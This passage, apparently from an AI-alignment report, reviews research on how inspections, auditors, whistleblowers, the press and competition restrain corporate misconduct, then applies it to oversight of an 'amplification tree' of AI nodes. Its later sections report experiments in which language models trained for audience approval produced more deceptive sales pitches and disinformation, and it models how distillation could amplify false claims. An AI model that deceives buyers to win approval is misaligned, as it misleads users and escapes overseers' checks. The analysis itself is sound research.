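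Braithwaite (2022) writes in *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment* that there is little evidence that punishing corporations deters them, and much stronger evidence for detecting offenses and responding with a mix of measures. Deterrence is close to zero where detection is rare and the expected punishment is low compared with the gain. Braithwaite would still punish corporations more than governments do now, partly because deterrence can help to motivate other, more effective strategies (Braithwaite 2018). For example, a friendly warning from an inspector may work better if the manager knows that a fine could follow. If so, studies of punishment alone would understate its contribution.

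### Inspections by lottery

California's safety regulator picked workplaces at random for inspection in industries with many injuries, so the inspected workplaces were no worse to begin with, on average, than the others. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were not picked. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, so a more thorough inspector could not raise the count by finding more injuries.

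Injuries fell by about 9.5 percent after an inspection, relative to the comparison group, and the cost of the claims fell by 26 percent. The researchers detected no effect on sales, employment, payroll, credit ratings or business survival.

The researchers did not have the list from which the regulator had drawn its sample, so they had to build the comparison group by matching. For that reason, the US Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, treats it as nonexperimental and rates its causal evidence as moderate. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected workplaces they visited. However, injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, as expected if the groups were comparable.

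Levine (2012) testified to Congress that such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. If so, many employers had been overlooking safety improvements that would have paid for themselves, which a firm in Becker's model would never do. Part of the effect may have come from inspectors pointing out hazards that managers had neglected.

The same three researchers later studied a larger lottery run by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) between 2001 and 2010. It covered 13,251 workplaces that had reported injury rates two to four times the national average. According to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study, selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 percent over four years. The result narrowly missed statistical significance, as chance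 alone would produce a difference at least as large 7 percent of the time.

OSHA inspected about 80 percent of the selected workplaces, and those inspections reduced serious injuries by an estimated 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so the agency spent roughly $4,250 for each serious injury prevented. This is cheap if the estimate is right, but the effect is less than half as large as the one in California. The federal result deserves more weight because the sample was much larger and the researchers could compare workplaces that were selected in an actual lottery with those that were not. But within the next three years OSHA also inspected 24 percent of the workplaces that had not been selected, which probably made the difference between the groups look smaller.

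### DuPont and C8

Some harm escapes effective inspection. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, examined one such case using thousands of internal company documents disclosed in lawsuits. DuPont used a toxic chemical, PFOA (or C8), to make Teflon in West Virginia. From 1951 to 2013, it released the chemical into the air, ground and drinking water of nearby communities.

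By 1984, people inside the company knew that C8 was toxic, did not break down in the environment and accumulated in human blood. That year they learned that it had entered local water supplies. Executives met to consider three options: stop using C8, keep using it and pay to reduce the emissions, or keep using it without reducing them. They chose the third option, and the company doubled production. They knew of the danger to the company, and insiders called C8 its "number one legal issue".

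Shapira and Zingales calculated whether DuPont's choice made financial sense. The company began to pay significant penalties only 33 years after the 1984 meeting. They use a discount rate equivalent to about 7 percent a year, which makes $1 billion in 2017 worth $100 million in 1984. Even if the executives had foreseen a billion-dollar penalty, not reducing emissions could have been the most profitable option as long as they put the chance of being caught and punished below 19 percent.

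In Becker's terms, the break-even probability of punishment (p) was 0.19 and the penalty (F) was worth $100 million, which implies a gain of about $19 million in 1984 money. If the same billion dollars had been due at once, the break-even probability would have been about 2 percent, so the delay made the penalty one-tenth as effective.

Nobody knows what probability the executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales find it hard to imagine that it was above 19 percent, because it took a combination of unlikely events to hold DuPont accountable for the pollution.

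Regulation did little to raise the odds of detection. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont helped shape, exempted chemicals already in use from its rules for new ones. For existing chemicals, it relied on companies to report damaging information about their own products, so a company with a very profitable chemical had a reason not to look for any. Once the regulator had such information about C8, DuPont could still weaken enforcement, for example by hiring former regulators.

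Reputation might have been a faster check than the courts, but by the time the news came out, the people responsible in the 1980s had died, retired or escaped unscathed, and press coverage did not mention them. The penalties failed the condition of reach because they fell on later managers and shareholders.

Litigation, regulation and reputation, which people usually expect to make up for each other's weaknesses, all failed in DuPont's case, largely because they depended on information that the company controlled. Shapira and Zingales identified this common cause in a 2017 working paper. Larger fines might therefore not have helped, because they would have given DuPont even more reason to hide what it knew. Shapira and Zingales would rather improve the flow of information, for example by letting insiders bring environmental claims on the government's behalf.

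The researchers chose DuPont because it seemed an unlikely offender. It was large, respected and known for long-term thinking, and it could afford to cut its emissions. The case therefore counts against the idea that a firm's good character is enough when the law is weak. It also shows that a firm can operate under courts and regulators for decades without much restraint from either. But a single case cannot show how often firms act this way, and researchers could study this one so closely only because the lawsuits eventually succeeded.

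### Small changes in enforcement and no law at all

The California study compared inspected workplaces with uninspected ones that were also subject to safety law. The uninspected workplaces could be inspected in another year, and their injured workers could still claim compensation. If the threat of inspection made every workplace in the state safer, the comparison would not measure that benefit, because both groups shared it. A study of press releases about safety violations found that firms do react to the punishment of others.

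In Becker's model, the effect of a small change in the law can differ greatly from the effect of having no law at all. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 firms each have one opportunity to profit from a harmful offense, with a one-in-three chance of detection and a penalty of $30 million. A firm that considers only money commits the offense if it is worth more than $10 million. If the government raises the penalty by 10 percent, to $33 million, that threshold rises to $11 million.

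In economy A, all 1,000 firms consider only money. The offense is worth less than $10 million to 900 of them, between $10 million and $11 million to 5, and more than $11 million to 95. In economy B, 850 firms would refuse to commit the offense at any price. Of the other 150, it is worth less than $10 million to 50, between $10 million and $11 million to 5, and more than $11 million to 95.

| Economy | Offenses at a $30 million penalty | Offenses at a $33 million penalty | Offenses with no penalty |
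|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 95 | 1,000 |
| B | 100 | 95 | 150 |

A study of the higher penalty would find a 5 percent drop in offenses in both economies, even though the original penalty prevents 90 percent of offenses in economy A and only a third in economy B. With a larger sample or a better lottery, the study would measure the 5 percent more precisely, but it still would not measure the figures in the last column.

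A study that finds no effect is just as ambiguous. The existing penalties may already deter nearly everyone they could, or they may deter nobody. NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation* points to some evidence that punishment must reach a minimum certainty before it deters anyone, so a small increase in certainty from a very low level might change nothing.

Abolishing the law would also change much more than the expected fine. Laws define what counts as unacceptable conduct, and court cases can produce the evidence that damages a firm's reputation. Simpson and colleagues raise the possibility that the bad publicity from a prosecution deters firms more than the prosecution itself does. Customers and lenders would therefore lose information if the courts disappeared. Insurers and trade associations might respond by setting their own rules, but a study of higher fines cannot show how well those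 rules would work.

One extra inspection seems to prevent a few percent of a workplace's serious injuries, so law probably prevents some harm even at the margin. The evidence does not show whether law explains most of firms' safety record or only a modest part. The premise that firms depend *heavily* on external checks is therefore plausible but unproven for law, and even odds remain a fair starting point for judging what a firm's good record implies about a tree. Better odds would require evidence from organizations that the law did not reach, or evidence about the other checks.

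## Auditors, employees and the press as detectors of misconduct

A fine does not deter a firm if the authority that could impose it never learns of the offense. DuPont kept polluting for decades largely because it controlled the evidence. Becker's model treats the chance of detection as a single number, but in practice that chance depends on who sees what a firm does and whether they gain or lose by reporting it. Government inspectors see some of it, and auditors, employees, reporters and investors see much of the rest. Several studies measure how much these other groups contribute to detection.

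### Who exposed American corporate frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They started with class actions by shareholders who claimed a company had misled them. Law firms file such suits almost automatically after a sharp fall in a share price, so few serious frauds at big companies would be missing. The sample includes only companies with at least $750 million in assets and excludes suits that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million.

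They then read about 800 news articles per case to find out whose actions first led to the exposure. This was not always the person the press later called the whistleblower. For the energy company Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee usually known as the whistleblower.

In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own managers or board revealed the problem. The table shows who exposed the other 152. The last column gives more weight to cases that led to larger settlements and fines.

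| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 22 | 14% | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% | 16% |
| Media | 20 | 13% | 24% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 7% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 7% | 6% |
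| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% | 2% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% | 4% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% | 2% |

No group exposed even a fifth of the cases. Auditors and the SEC, the federal agency that polices financial markets, have an explicit duty to look for false accounts. Together they exposed 26 frauds, the same number as employees, who have no such duty.

Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern partly by how hard it is to find evidence. Employees and aviation or drug regulators come across it in their ordinary work, while short sellers have to search through financial reports. In their statistical model, a potential detector without inside access was 15 percentage points less likely to be the one who exposed a fraud. This difference was no longer statistically significant when larger frauds were given more weight, perhaps because outsiders are willing to undertake a difficult search if the potential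 reward is large enough.

Employees usually suffered for speaking up. In more than a third of the employee cases, the source stayed anonymous. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, said he would not speak up again.

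For some employees, the reasons to expose a fraud outweighed the personal consequences. About a third of the named employees may have wanted to avoid legal liability for a fraud they had become involved in. Others stood to gain money under the False Claims Act, which lets a person who reveals a fraud against the federal government collect 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. The government pays for much of American health care, so health care employees are more likely to qualify. Employees exposed 41 percent of the health care frauds in the sample (7 of 17), compared with 14 percent of the frauds in other industries. The rewards don't seem to have led to many baseless accusations, since a smaller share of suits was frivolous in health care than in other industries.

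The shares may understate the part employees play, because a reporter may never reveal that an employee secretly tipped them off, and the case then counts as the media's. The sample also includes only frauds that became public. It omits frauds that a board stopped in the first month and frauds that a manager decided against for fear of the auditor, since neither kind leads to a lawsuit. The table therefore shows who exposes fraud after a company's internal controls have failed, but not who prevents it.

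### How much fraud stays hidden

The same researchers later estimated how many frauds nobody exposes. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, start from a simple identity. The share of firms that commit fraud and get caught equals the share that commit fraud multiplied by the chance that a fraud gets caught. Rearranged:

true fraud = caught fraud / detection probability.

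Caught fraud is on the public record. To find the detection probability, the researchers needed a group of firms in which nearly every fraud was discovered, and the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen gave them one.

Andersen audited Enron and about a fifth of large listed American companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, its other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look for anything Andersen might have missed. Reporters and short sellers also searched these companies for another scandal.

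Suppose that a share f of companies was committing fraud, whoever audited them. Among former Andersen clients, the extra scrutiny exposes all of it, so the share caught is f. Among other companies, the usual detection probability d applies, and the share caught is f × d. Dividing one by the other gives

(f × d) / f = d.

The unknown amount of fraud cancels out, leaving a ratio of two observable figures. The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies. It counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.

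The ratio was 0.29 for frauds that auditors helped to expose, 0.34 for accounts that companies had to correct, 0.47 for securities fraud in general and 0.52 for cases that the SEC pursued. The researchers trust the first two most, because new auditors were well placed to find that kind of misconduct. Combining those two gives a detection probability of 0.33, with a 95 percent range of 0.24 to 0.45, which means that about two frauds in three stay hidden.

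In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.39 percent of large listed companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. So the estimate of all securities fraud, hidden and exposed, is

3.39% / 0.332 ≈ 10%,

with a range of 7 to 14 percent.

This figure depends on two assumptions. The first is that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies before the collapse. The researchers checked eight indicators of fraud and found no sign that they were. The second is that the scrutiny exposed all the fraud among former Andersen clients. If it exposed only 80 percent, the true detection probability would be 0.27 and about 13 percent of companies would be committing fraud. The researchers therefore regard 10 percent as a lower bound.

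The 10 percent figure depends about as much on a less obvious choice, which is to apply a detection probability estimated from accounting misconduct to all securities fraud. Using the researchers' estimate of the detection probability for securities fraud itself, 0.47, lowers the figure to 7 percent.

These frauds are also only alleged, because the companies settled before any verdict and no court established that anyone intended to deceive. In some cases, the company had failed to tell shareholders about a different offense. The auction house Sotheby's, for instance, had not disclosed that much of its revenue depended on fixing prices with its rival Christie's.

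The comparison is designed to measure detection separately from deterrence. All the frauds had begun before the scrutiny did, and nobody expected Andersen to collapse, so the scrutiny could not have discouraged them. But like the studies of inspections, the comparison covers only companies that already had outside checks.

Even so, the estimate makes a good record weaker evidence of safety. In the earlier illustrative calculation, safe and unsafe firms under strong checks had a 0.95 and a 0.80 chance of a good record. If two-thirds of bad records look good because nobody exposed the harm, those chances rise to 0.98 and 0.93. A good record then raises the probability that a firm's structure is safe from 50 percent to only 51 percent, instead of 54. A bad record still lowers it to 20 percent. Fraud may be easier to hide than an explosion or a collapsed bridge, so the correction should be smaller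 for such visible harms.

### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

Auditors see a company's books every year, yet they exposed only about one fraud in ten. One reason may be that auditors who expose a fraud risk losing the client. Half of the 16 who did so lost the client within about a year, compared with 15 percent of auditors at companies where some other outsider exposed the fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no clear sign that these 16 auditors made up for the loss by winning new clients.

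After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 moved the hiring and firing of auditors from managers to a committee of independent directors, auditors' share of the exposed frauds rose from 6 percent to 24 percent. The comparison can't show how much of the rise came from the new way of hiring. The law also barred audit firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audit, Andersen's fate had just frightened the profession, and auditors exposed only 7 of the frauds before the law and 9 after it.

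An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer to an answer. Since 1996, the state's High Court has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors could lose their licenses for filing false reports, and they could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row.

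For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants. To check the existing system, they sent independent engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Auditors placed 73 percent of plants just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, while the engineers found only 19 percent in that range.

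Many auditors had probably not measured anything. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the sampling and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Plants wanted passing reports, and auditors could produce them most cheaply by inventing the numbers.

The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which changed four things:

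1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of all pollution readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

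Pollution was also lower at plants in the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in an independent survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was at the dirtiest plants. The legal limits and penalties had not changed. The regulator already had considerable power and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. But it considered the old audits too unreliable to act on, and plants presumably cleaned up once they expected it to receive accurate ones.

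The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues think that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even if measurements were occasionally repeated. If nobody repeated the measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the numbers. Random assignment would do little good if the fee did not cover the cost of sampling.

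The old audit system was nominally an external check, but it failed because firms chose and paid their own auditors. Of all the evidence on detection, the Gujarat experiment most directly supports the premise that firms' conduct depends on outside checks, because it measured the effect on the harm itself, pollution. It does not show that conduct depends heavily on them, since the fall of 0.21 standard deviations was worthwhile but moderate, and government inspectors visited plants in both groups throughout.

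Some of the Gujarat reform would be easy to copy inside an amplification tree. The tree's procedure could assign reviewing nodes at random, so that no node could choose a lenient reviewer. Reviewers would also have no fee or client to lose, which removes the motive that corrupted the auditors. The repeat measurements are harder to copy. The engineers in Gujarat took their own samples from the chimney, whereas a second reviewing node would mostly reread what the first had read and be prone to the same mistakes. The tree also has no equivalent of the regulator, which could cut off a plant's electricity.

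### What publicity adds

Reporters can reach people who would never see a regulator's file, including a firm's workers, customers and competitors. In 2009, OSHA began sending local newspapers and trade publications a press release whenever an inspection led to a large fine. The unannounced cutoff was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but where the cutoff was $40,000, only the first would appear in a press release.

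*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to measure how a press release about one workplace affected others. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. Other workplaces also had fewer injuries afterwards. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson taught, later inspections found 73 percent fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometers of the one in the news. The effect weakened with distance but persisted up to 50 kilometers away.

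Unlike the Andersen comparison, this one captures deterrence, because the workplaces that improved were not the ones in the news. Despite the figure of 210, OSHA could not replace its inspectors with publicity, because every press release described the results of an inspection.

Publicity also needs an audience that can act on it. In a 2017 draft of the paper, Johnson found that workplaces improved only in areas with strong labor unions, where workers could more easily use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Customers can also respond. Starbucks stopped buying from a maker of food flavorings a week after OSHA publicized violations there.

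*When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) found that after a local newspaper closed, violations at listed companies' local facilities rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent over the next three years. The data covered 26,450 violations, including pollution, unsafe workplaces and securities fraud, at 10,647 facilities between 2000 and 2017. Local economic conditions did not explain the result.

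Penalties rose much more than the number of violations, so the offenses may have become more serious rather than much more common. The study counts only violations that a federal agency found and penalized. If newspapers had also been tipping off the agencies, the agencies would have missed some violations after a paper closed, and the true increase would be larger. The facilities still faced regulators, courts and the national press, so the result measures the effect of losing one check among many.

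Heese and colleagues had reason to expect no effect, because local newspapers sell advertising to local companies and many of their readers work there. This gives the newspapers some of the same conflict of interest as an auditor in Gujarat. The conflict may be why, in the study of 216 frauds, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* broke 10 of the 11 cases that daily newspapers exposed, since a newspaper with many advertisers can afford to lose one. Large newspapers may also attract better tips.

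### Insiders who can report outside

Much of what outsiders learn about a firm starts with an employee who has a life outside it and can take information to a prosecutor, a regulator or a newspaper. In a self-contained tree, every insider is a copy of the same reasoner, stops running within a day and can speak only to other nodes. Each of these differences separately affects how information could reach outsiders.

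Few corporate frauds can happen without several employees knowing. Most of them keep quiet, but exposure needs only one who does not. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 employees know about a fraud and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

If the employees were 50 copies of one person, all in the same situation and all making the same choice, the chance that anyone reports the fraud would stay at 2 percent. Real nodes would see different questions and might choose differently, which would put the chance between 2 percent and the figure for 50 different employees. Copying helps if the person would always report a fraud, because every copy would too, and no firm can count on that from its staff. But a tree depends on one person's character, while a firm does not need to know in advance which of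 its employees will speak up.

Firms also gain from replacing people, because new managers have less reason to protect their predecessors' secrets. Most of the 64 cases in which a company revealed its own misconduct followed a change of management or a financial crisis. At ICG, one of the companies in the sample, a new chief executive forced the company to reveal its misconduct, resigned after a few months and was running another company within a year. A tree does not gain in this way, because the replacement for any node is the same reasoner.

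Because a node is short-lived, it has no reason to fear being fired, losing its career or being driven out of town, the threats that keep most employees quiet. It also has no use for a reward and no fear of prison, the motives that led some employees to talk. Its remaining motive is whatever conscience it copied from the original person. That might be enough, but a node has little time to gather evidence. An employee can notice that this year's accounts contradict last year's, keep the documents and pursue a case for five or ten years. A node knows only its one question and the answers it has received, and any suspicion it does not write down is lost when it stops.

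Even if a node writes down a warning, the warning reaches outsiders only if every node above passes it on. In a tree with ten levels below the root, ten nodes have to pass on a warning from the bottom. If each does so with a probability of 0.99, the warning reaches outsiders about 90 percent of the time. If the probability is 0.8, this falls to about 11 percent.

Even conscientious nodes would have to drop some warnings. If one node in a thousand raised a false alarm, a tree of 88,573 nodes would produce about 89 false alarms, and a root that reads only a few sentences could not consider them all. Managers filter reports for the same reason, but an employee whose manager drops a warning can report it to someone else, and can try elsewhere if an agency ignores it. Reporting outside the firm does not always work either. The SEC failed to act on six substantive complaints about the financier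 Bernard Madoff.

Outsiders who expose fraud without an insider's help rely on traces that a firm leaves in the world, such as published accounts, unhappy customers or smoke from a chimney. A self-contained tree leaves no such traces while it is working, so they cannot make up for the absence of an employee, at least until the tree delivers its answer.

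## Competition as a restraint and as a cause of harm

Markets restrain firms in three ways: customers and workers can leave, firms that lose money close, and prices carry information about what a firm's choices cost elsewhere. A restaurant that serves bad food, for example, can lose its customers even if no inspector, auditor or reporter gets involved. But competition also rewards some kinds of harm, so its overall effect on firms' safety record is less clear than that of law or exposure.

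### Exit, failure and prices

The threat of losing customers works best against faults that customers notice and does little against deception they never discover. Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality even afterwards, as with a car repair that may not have been necessary. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated such markets with language models as buyers and sellers. Over repeated rounds, sellers got away with widespread fraud because buyers chose mainly on price. Human buyers might do better, since people in similar one-round experiments cooperated more successfully than the models did.

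Leaving also does nothing for people who were never customers. DuPont's neighbors had C8 in their drinking water whether or not they bought Teflon pans. Workers can leave a dangerous plant, but only if they know about the danger and can find another job.

Business failure removes wasteful firms. A builder that needs twice as much steel as its rivals will eventually run out of contracts. But failure removes any firm that earns too little, including one that spent money on precautions its customers did not value.

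If a flooded mine makes copper scarce, its price rises and manufacturers everywhere use less, although few of them know about the flood. Prices work this way for things that somebody owns and sells. But nobody sells the cleanliness of a river, so the price of a chemical leaves out the damage to the river unless a law makes the manufacturer pay for it.

### Evidence that competition reduces misconduct

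Jie Chen and three other finance researchers report in *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) that American firms under more competitive pressure commit less misconduct. They measured this pressure by comparing firms' descriptions of their products with what rivals were doing. Because well-run firms might choose different markets, they also examined large tariff cuts, which suddenly expose an industry to foreign competitors. Misconduct fell significantly after the cuts.

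Firms under competitive pressure also spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. Firms that committed misconduct later lost ground in their markets, but only where they faced strong competition. The threat of losing customers should work this way when customers learn of an offense and dislike it. Competition and good internal governance acted as substitutes, so competition mattered most in firms whose managers had more room to neglect their duties.

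### Evidence that competition spreads misconduct

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that people often blame greed for conduct that competition spreads. Suppose a factory owner dislikes hiring children and will give up some profit to avoid it. When a rival hires children and cuts its prices, the owner's profit falls, and the owner can afford to give up less of it. If competition is strong enough, the owner has to hire children or close.

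The same logic applies to bribes that reduce a firm's taxes, because the firm can pass the savings on to its customers. It does not apply to bribes that officials demand on top of a legal fee, because those raise the firm's costs and give it a reason to complain. Shleifer also expects moral pressure to work better on companies with profits to spare. He thinks competition probably improves ethics in the long run, because it makes societies richer and more willing to pay for good conduct.

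Shleifer supports his argument with examples, and other theorists have found limits to it. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model (*The Morality of Markets*, 2023), intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who care about consequences, though it may lower the standards of nonprofits and of unusually ethical suppliers. Thanassoulis (2022) finds that markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specializing, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional response.

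The best-known field evidence comes from car inspections in New York State. The state licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions and fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages therefore cannot compete on price, and most drivers want to pass. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analyzed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, an average of 1.6, and controlled for the neighborhood and the car's make, model, age and mileage.

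Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points without these controls and 0.09 with them. The increase is small, but only about 7 percent of cars failed, so one more rival meant that about one in a hundred of those cars passed instead.

A higher pass rate might have an innocent cause, such as cars in better condition in busy areas. Bennett and colleagues therefore compared groups in which the motive or the opportunity to cheat differed. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer before the test, but this also resets the monitors that check for faults, leaving them unready. The rules allowed two unready monitors in cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one in later cars, so erasing the codes worked better on the older cars.

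| Tests | Effect of one more nearby rival on the pass rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 onward | About 0 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch stations | About 0 |
| Stations that test only their own fleet | No increase |

Healthier cars are unlikely to explain the effect, because it appeared where cheating was easy and customers might leave. Drivers who failed a test were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the following year, and 40 percent of the stations that opened during the study closed within a year. Stations therefore faced strong pressure from the risks of losing customers and going out of business, but this pressure favored leniency because the people who breathed the exhaust were not the customers.

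The researchers caution that they cannot be sure competition caused the leniency, since garages choose where to open. They also estimate that the total effect was modest. At least 39,000 more tests, or about 0.14 percent of all tests, would have ended in failure if no station had had a rival within 0.2 miles. The state carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 and revoked 66 licenses, so some cheating continued despite active regulation.

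Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, studied the same question in Sweden, using 22.5 million roadworthiness tests from 2010 to 2015. Sweden had designed its market to reduce the incentive to break the rules. Habte and Holm used a statistical method, instrumental variables, to address the problem that stations choose their locations, and still found that stations in highly competitive markets were more lenient.

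The inspection studies and the tariff study are compatible. Competition pushes firms to do whatever wins customers, so it should discourage offenses that customers can see and dislike, and encourage offenses that benefit customers at others' expense.

### Language models trained to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition could have a similar effect on AI systems. Two small language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and an audience of 20 simulated people, all played by another language model, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

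The abstract reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales alongside 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5 percent increase in social media engagement alongside 188.6 percent more disinformation. The sales figure means that the trained model won about 56 percent of contests against its untrained version, instead of 50. The 14.0 percent figure comes from a different training method, under which the model won slightly fewer contests. The method that produced the 6.3 percent gain increased deceptive marketing by 5.7 percent.

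The table shows how often a separate judge model detected each problem before and after training with text feedback. For the last column, the researchers repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar traits instead of by short biographies.

| Problem | Model | Before | After | Relative change | Relative change, second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
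| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% | +6% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% | +47% |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 29.87% | +12% | +22% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.97% | +8% | +17% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% | +8% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% | +2% |
| Encouraging harmful acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16% | −4% |
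| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.37% | +40% | +2% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% | +77% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% | −3% |

Most rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Some of the increases were tiny. Llama's misrepresentation rose by three or four pitches in 1,024, which is less than the judge's results for the untrained model varied between runs. Qwen's disinformation on social media, by contrast, rose from about 17 posts to 49 and barely varied between runs.

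With the second audience, populism and misrepresentation rose again, but the other results were mixed. Under the simpler training method, five of the ten rates fell. It is also unclear how much of the harm came from competing. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 40 percent while its sales hardly improved, so the additional training itself may have been partly responsible.

El and Zou also showed Llama's pitches to real people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons. But neither these people nor the simulated buyers received the product. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention, and no customer could return the case. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might recognize and punish fabrications. The experiment therefore shows the effect of competition when buyers cannot check a seller's claims.

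Later experiments support that reading. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained models to bargain for their own gain, which made them stronger negotiators but less honest. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated an online marketplace with a system of reputations and warranties. When fees rose or debts mounted, sellers under that system almost never deceived buyers, but a price war partly undermined the protection.

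### A tree without rivals and a developer with them

A self-contained tree has no competitors, and its nodes have no customers. A node that answers badly therefore cannot lose business to a better one, but it also has no incentive to flatter customers or undercut prices. If New York's inspection stations had been nodes of this kind, they would have had no reason to pass a polluting car to keep its owner's business.

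The developer does have rivals, and competition with them can affect the tree in two ways. The simpler way is through the questions the developer asks. A developer that sells transit plans to cities might ask for the plan most likely to win the contract instead of the best plan. The nodes would then look for persuasive claims, even if no node had an interest in the sale.

Pressure can also enter through distillation. If the developer keeps only the answers that customers prefer, the process becomes much like the training in *Moloch's Bargain*. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of answers contain an appealing false claim, and that customers prefer such an answer to an honest one 60 percent of the time. The tree produces answers in pairs, and the next model learns from the winners. If d is the share of answers with a false claim, the share among the winners is

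d² + 2d(1 − d) × 0.6.

The first term covers pairs in which both answers contain a false claim, and the second covers mixed pairs that the false answer wins. One round raises the share only from 2 percent to 2.4 percent, but ten rounds raise it to about 11 percent if each new model reproduces the mix it learned from. El and Zou trained each model only once, whereas iterated amplification repeats the cycle many times.

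Rivalry can also affect how much checking the developer pays for. Nodes that review work cost money, and by Shleifer's reasoning a developer with a comfortable lead can afford more of them than one in a close race. Hanson expects liability and competition to push suppliers toward more testing, but this pressure depends on customers or courts discovering the failures that testing would have prevented.

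### What prices tell people who share a goal

Wentworth thinks a market can be useful even to nodes that all want the same thing, because prices carry information as well as incentives. A team whose members trust one another completely still has to decide which task is the best use of an engineer's afternoon, and the engineer may know about costs that nobody else can see.

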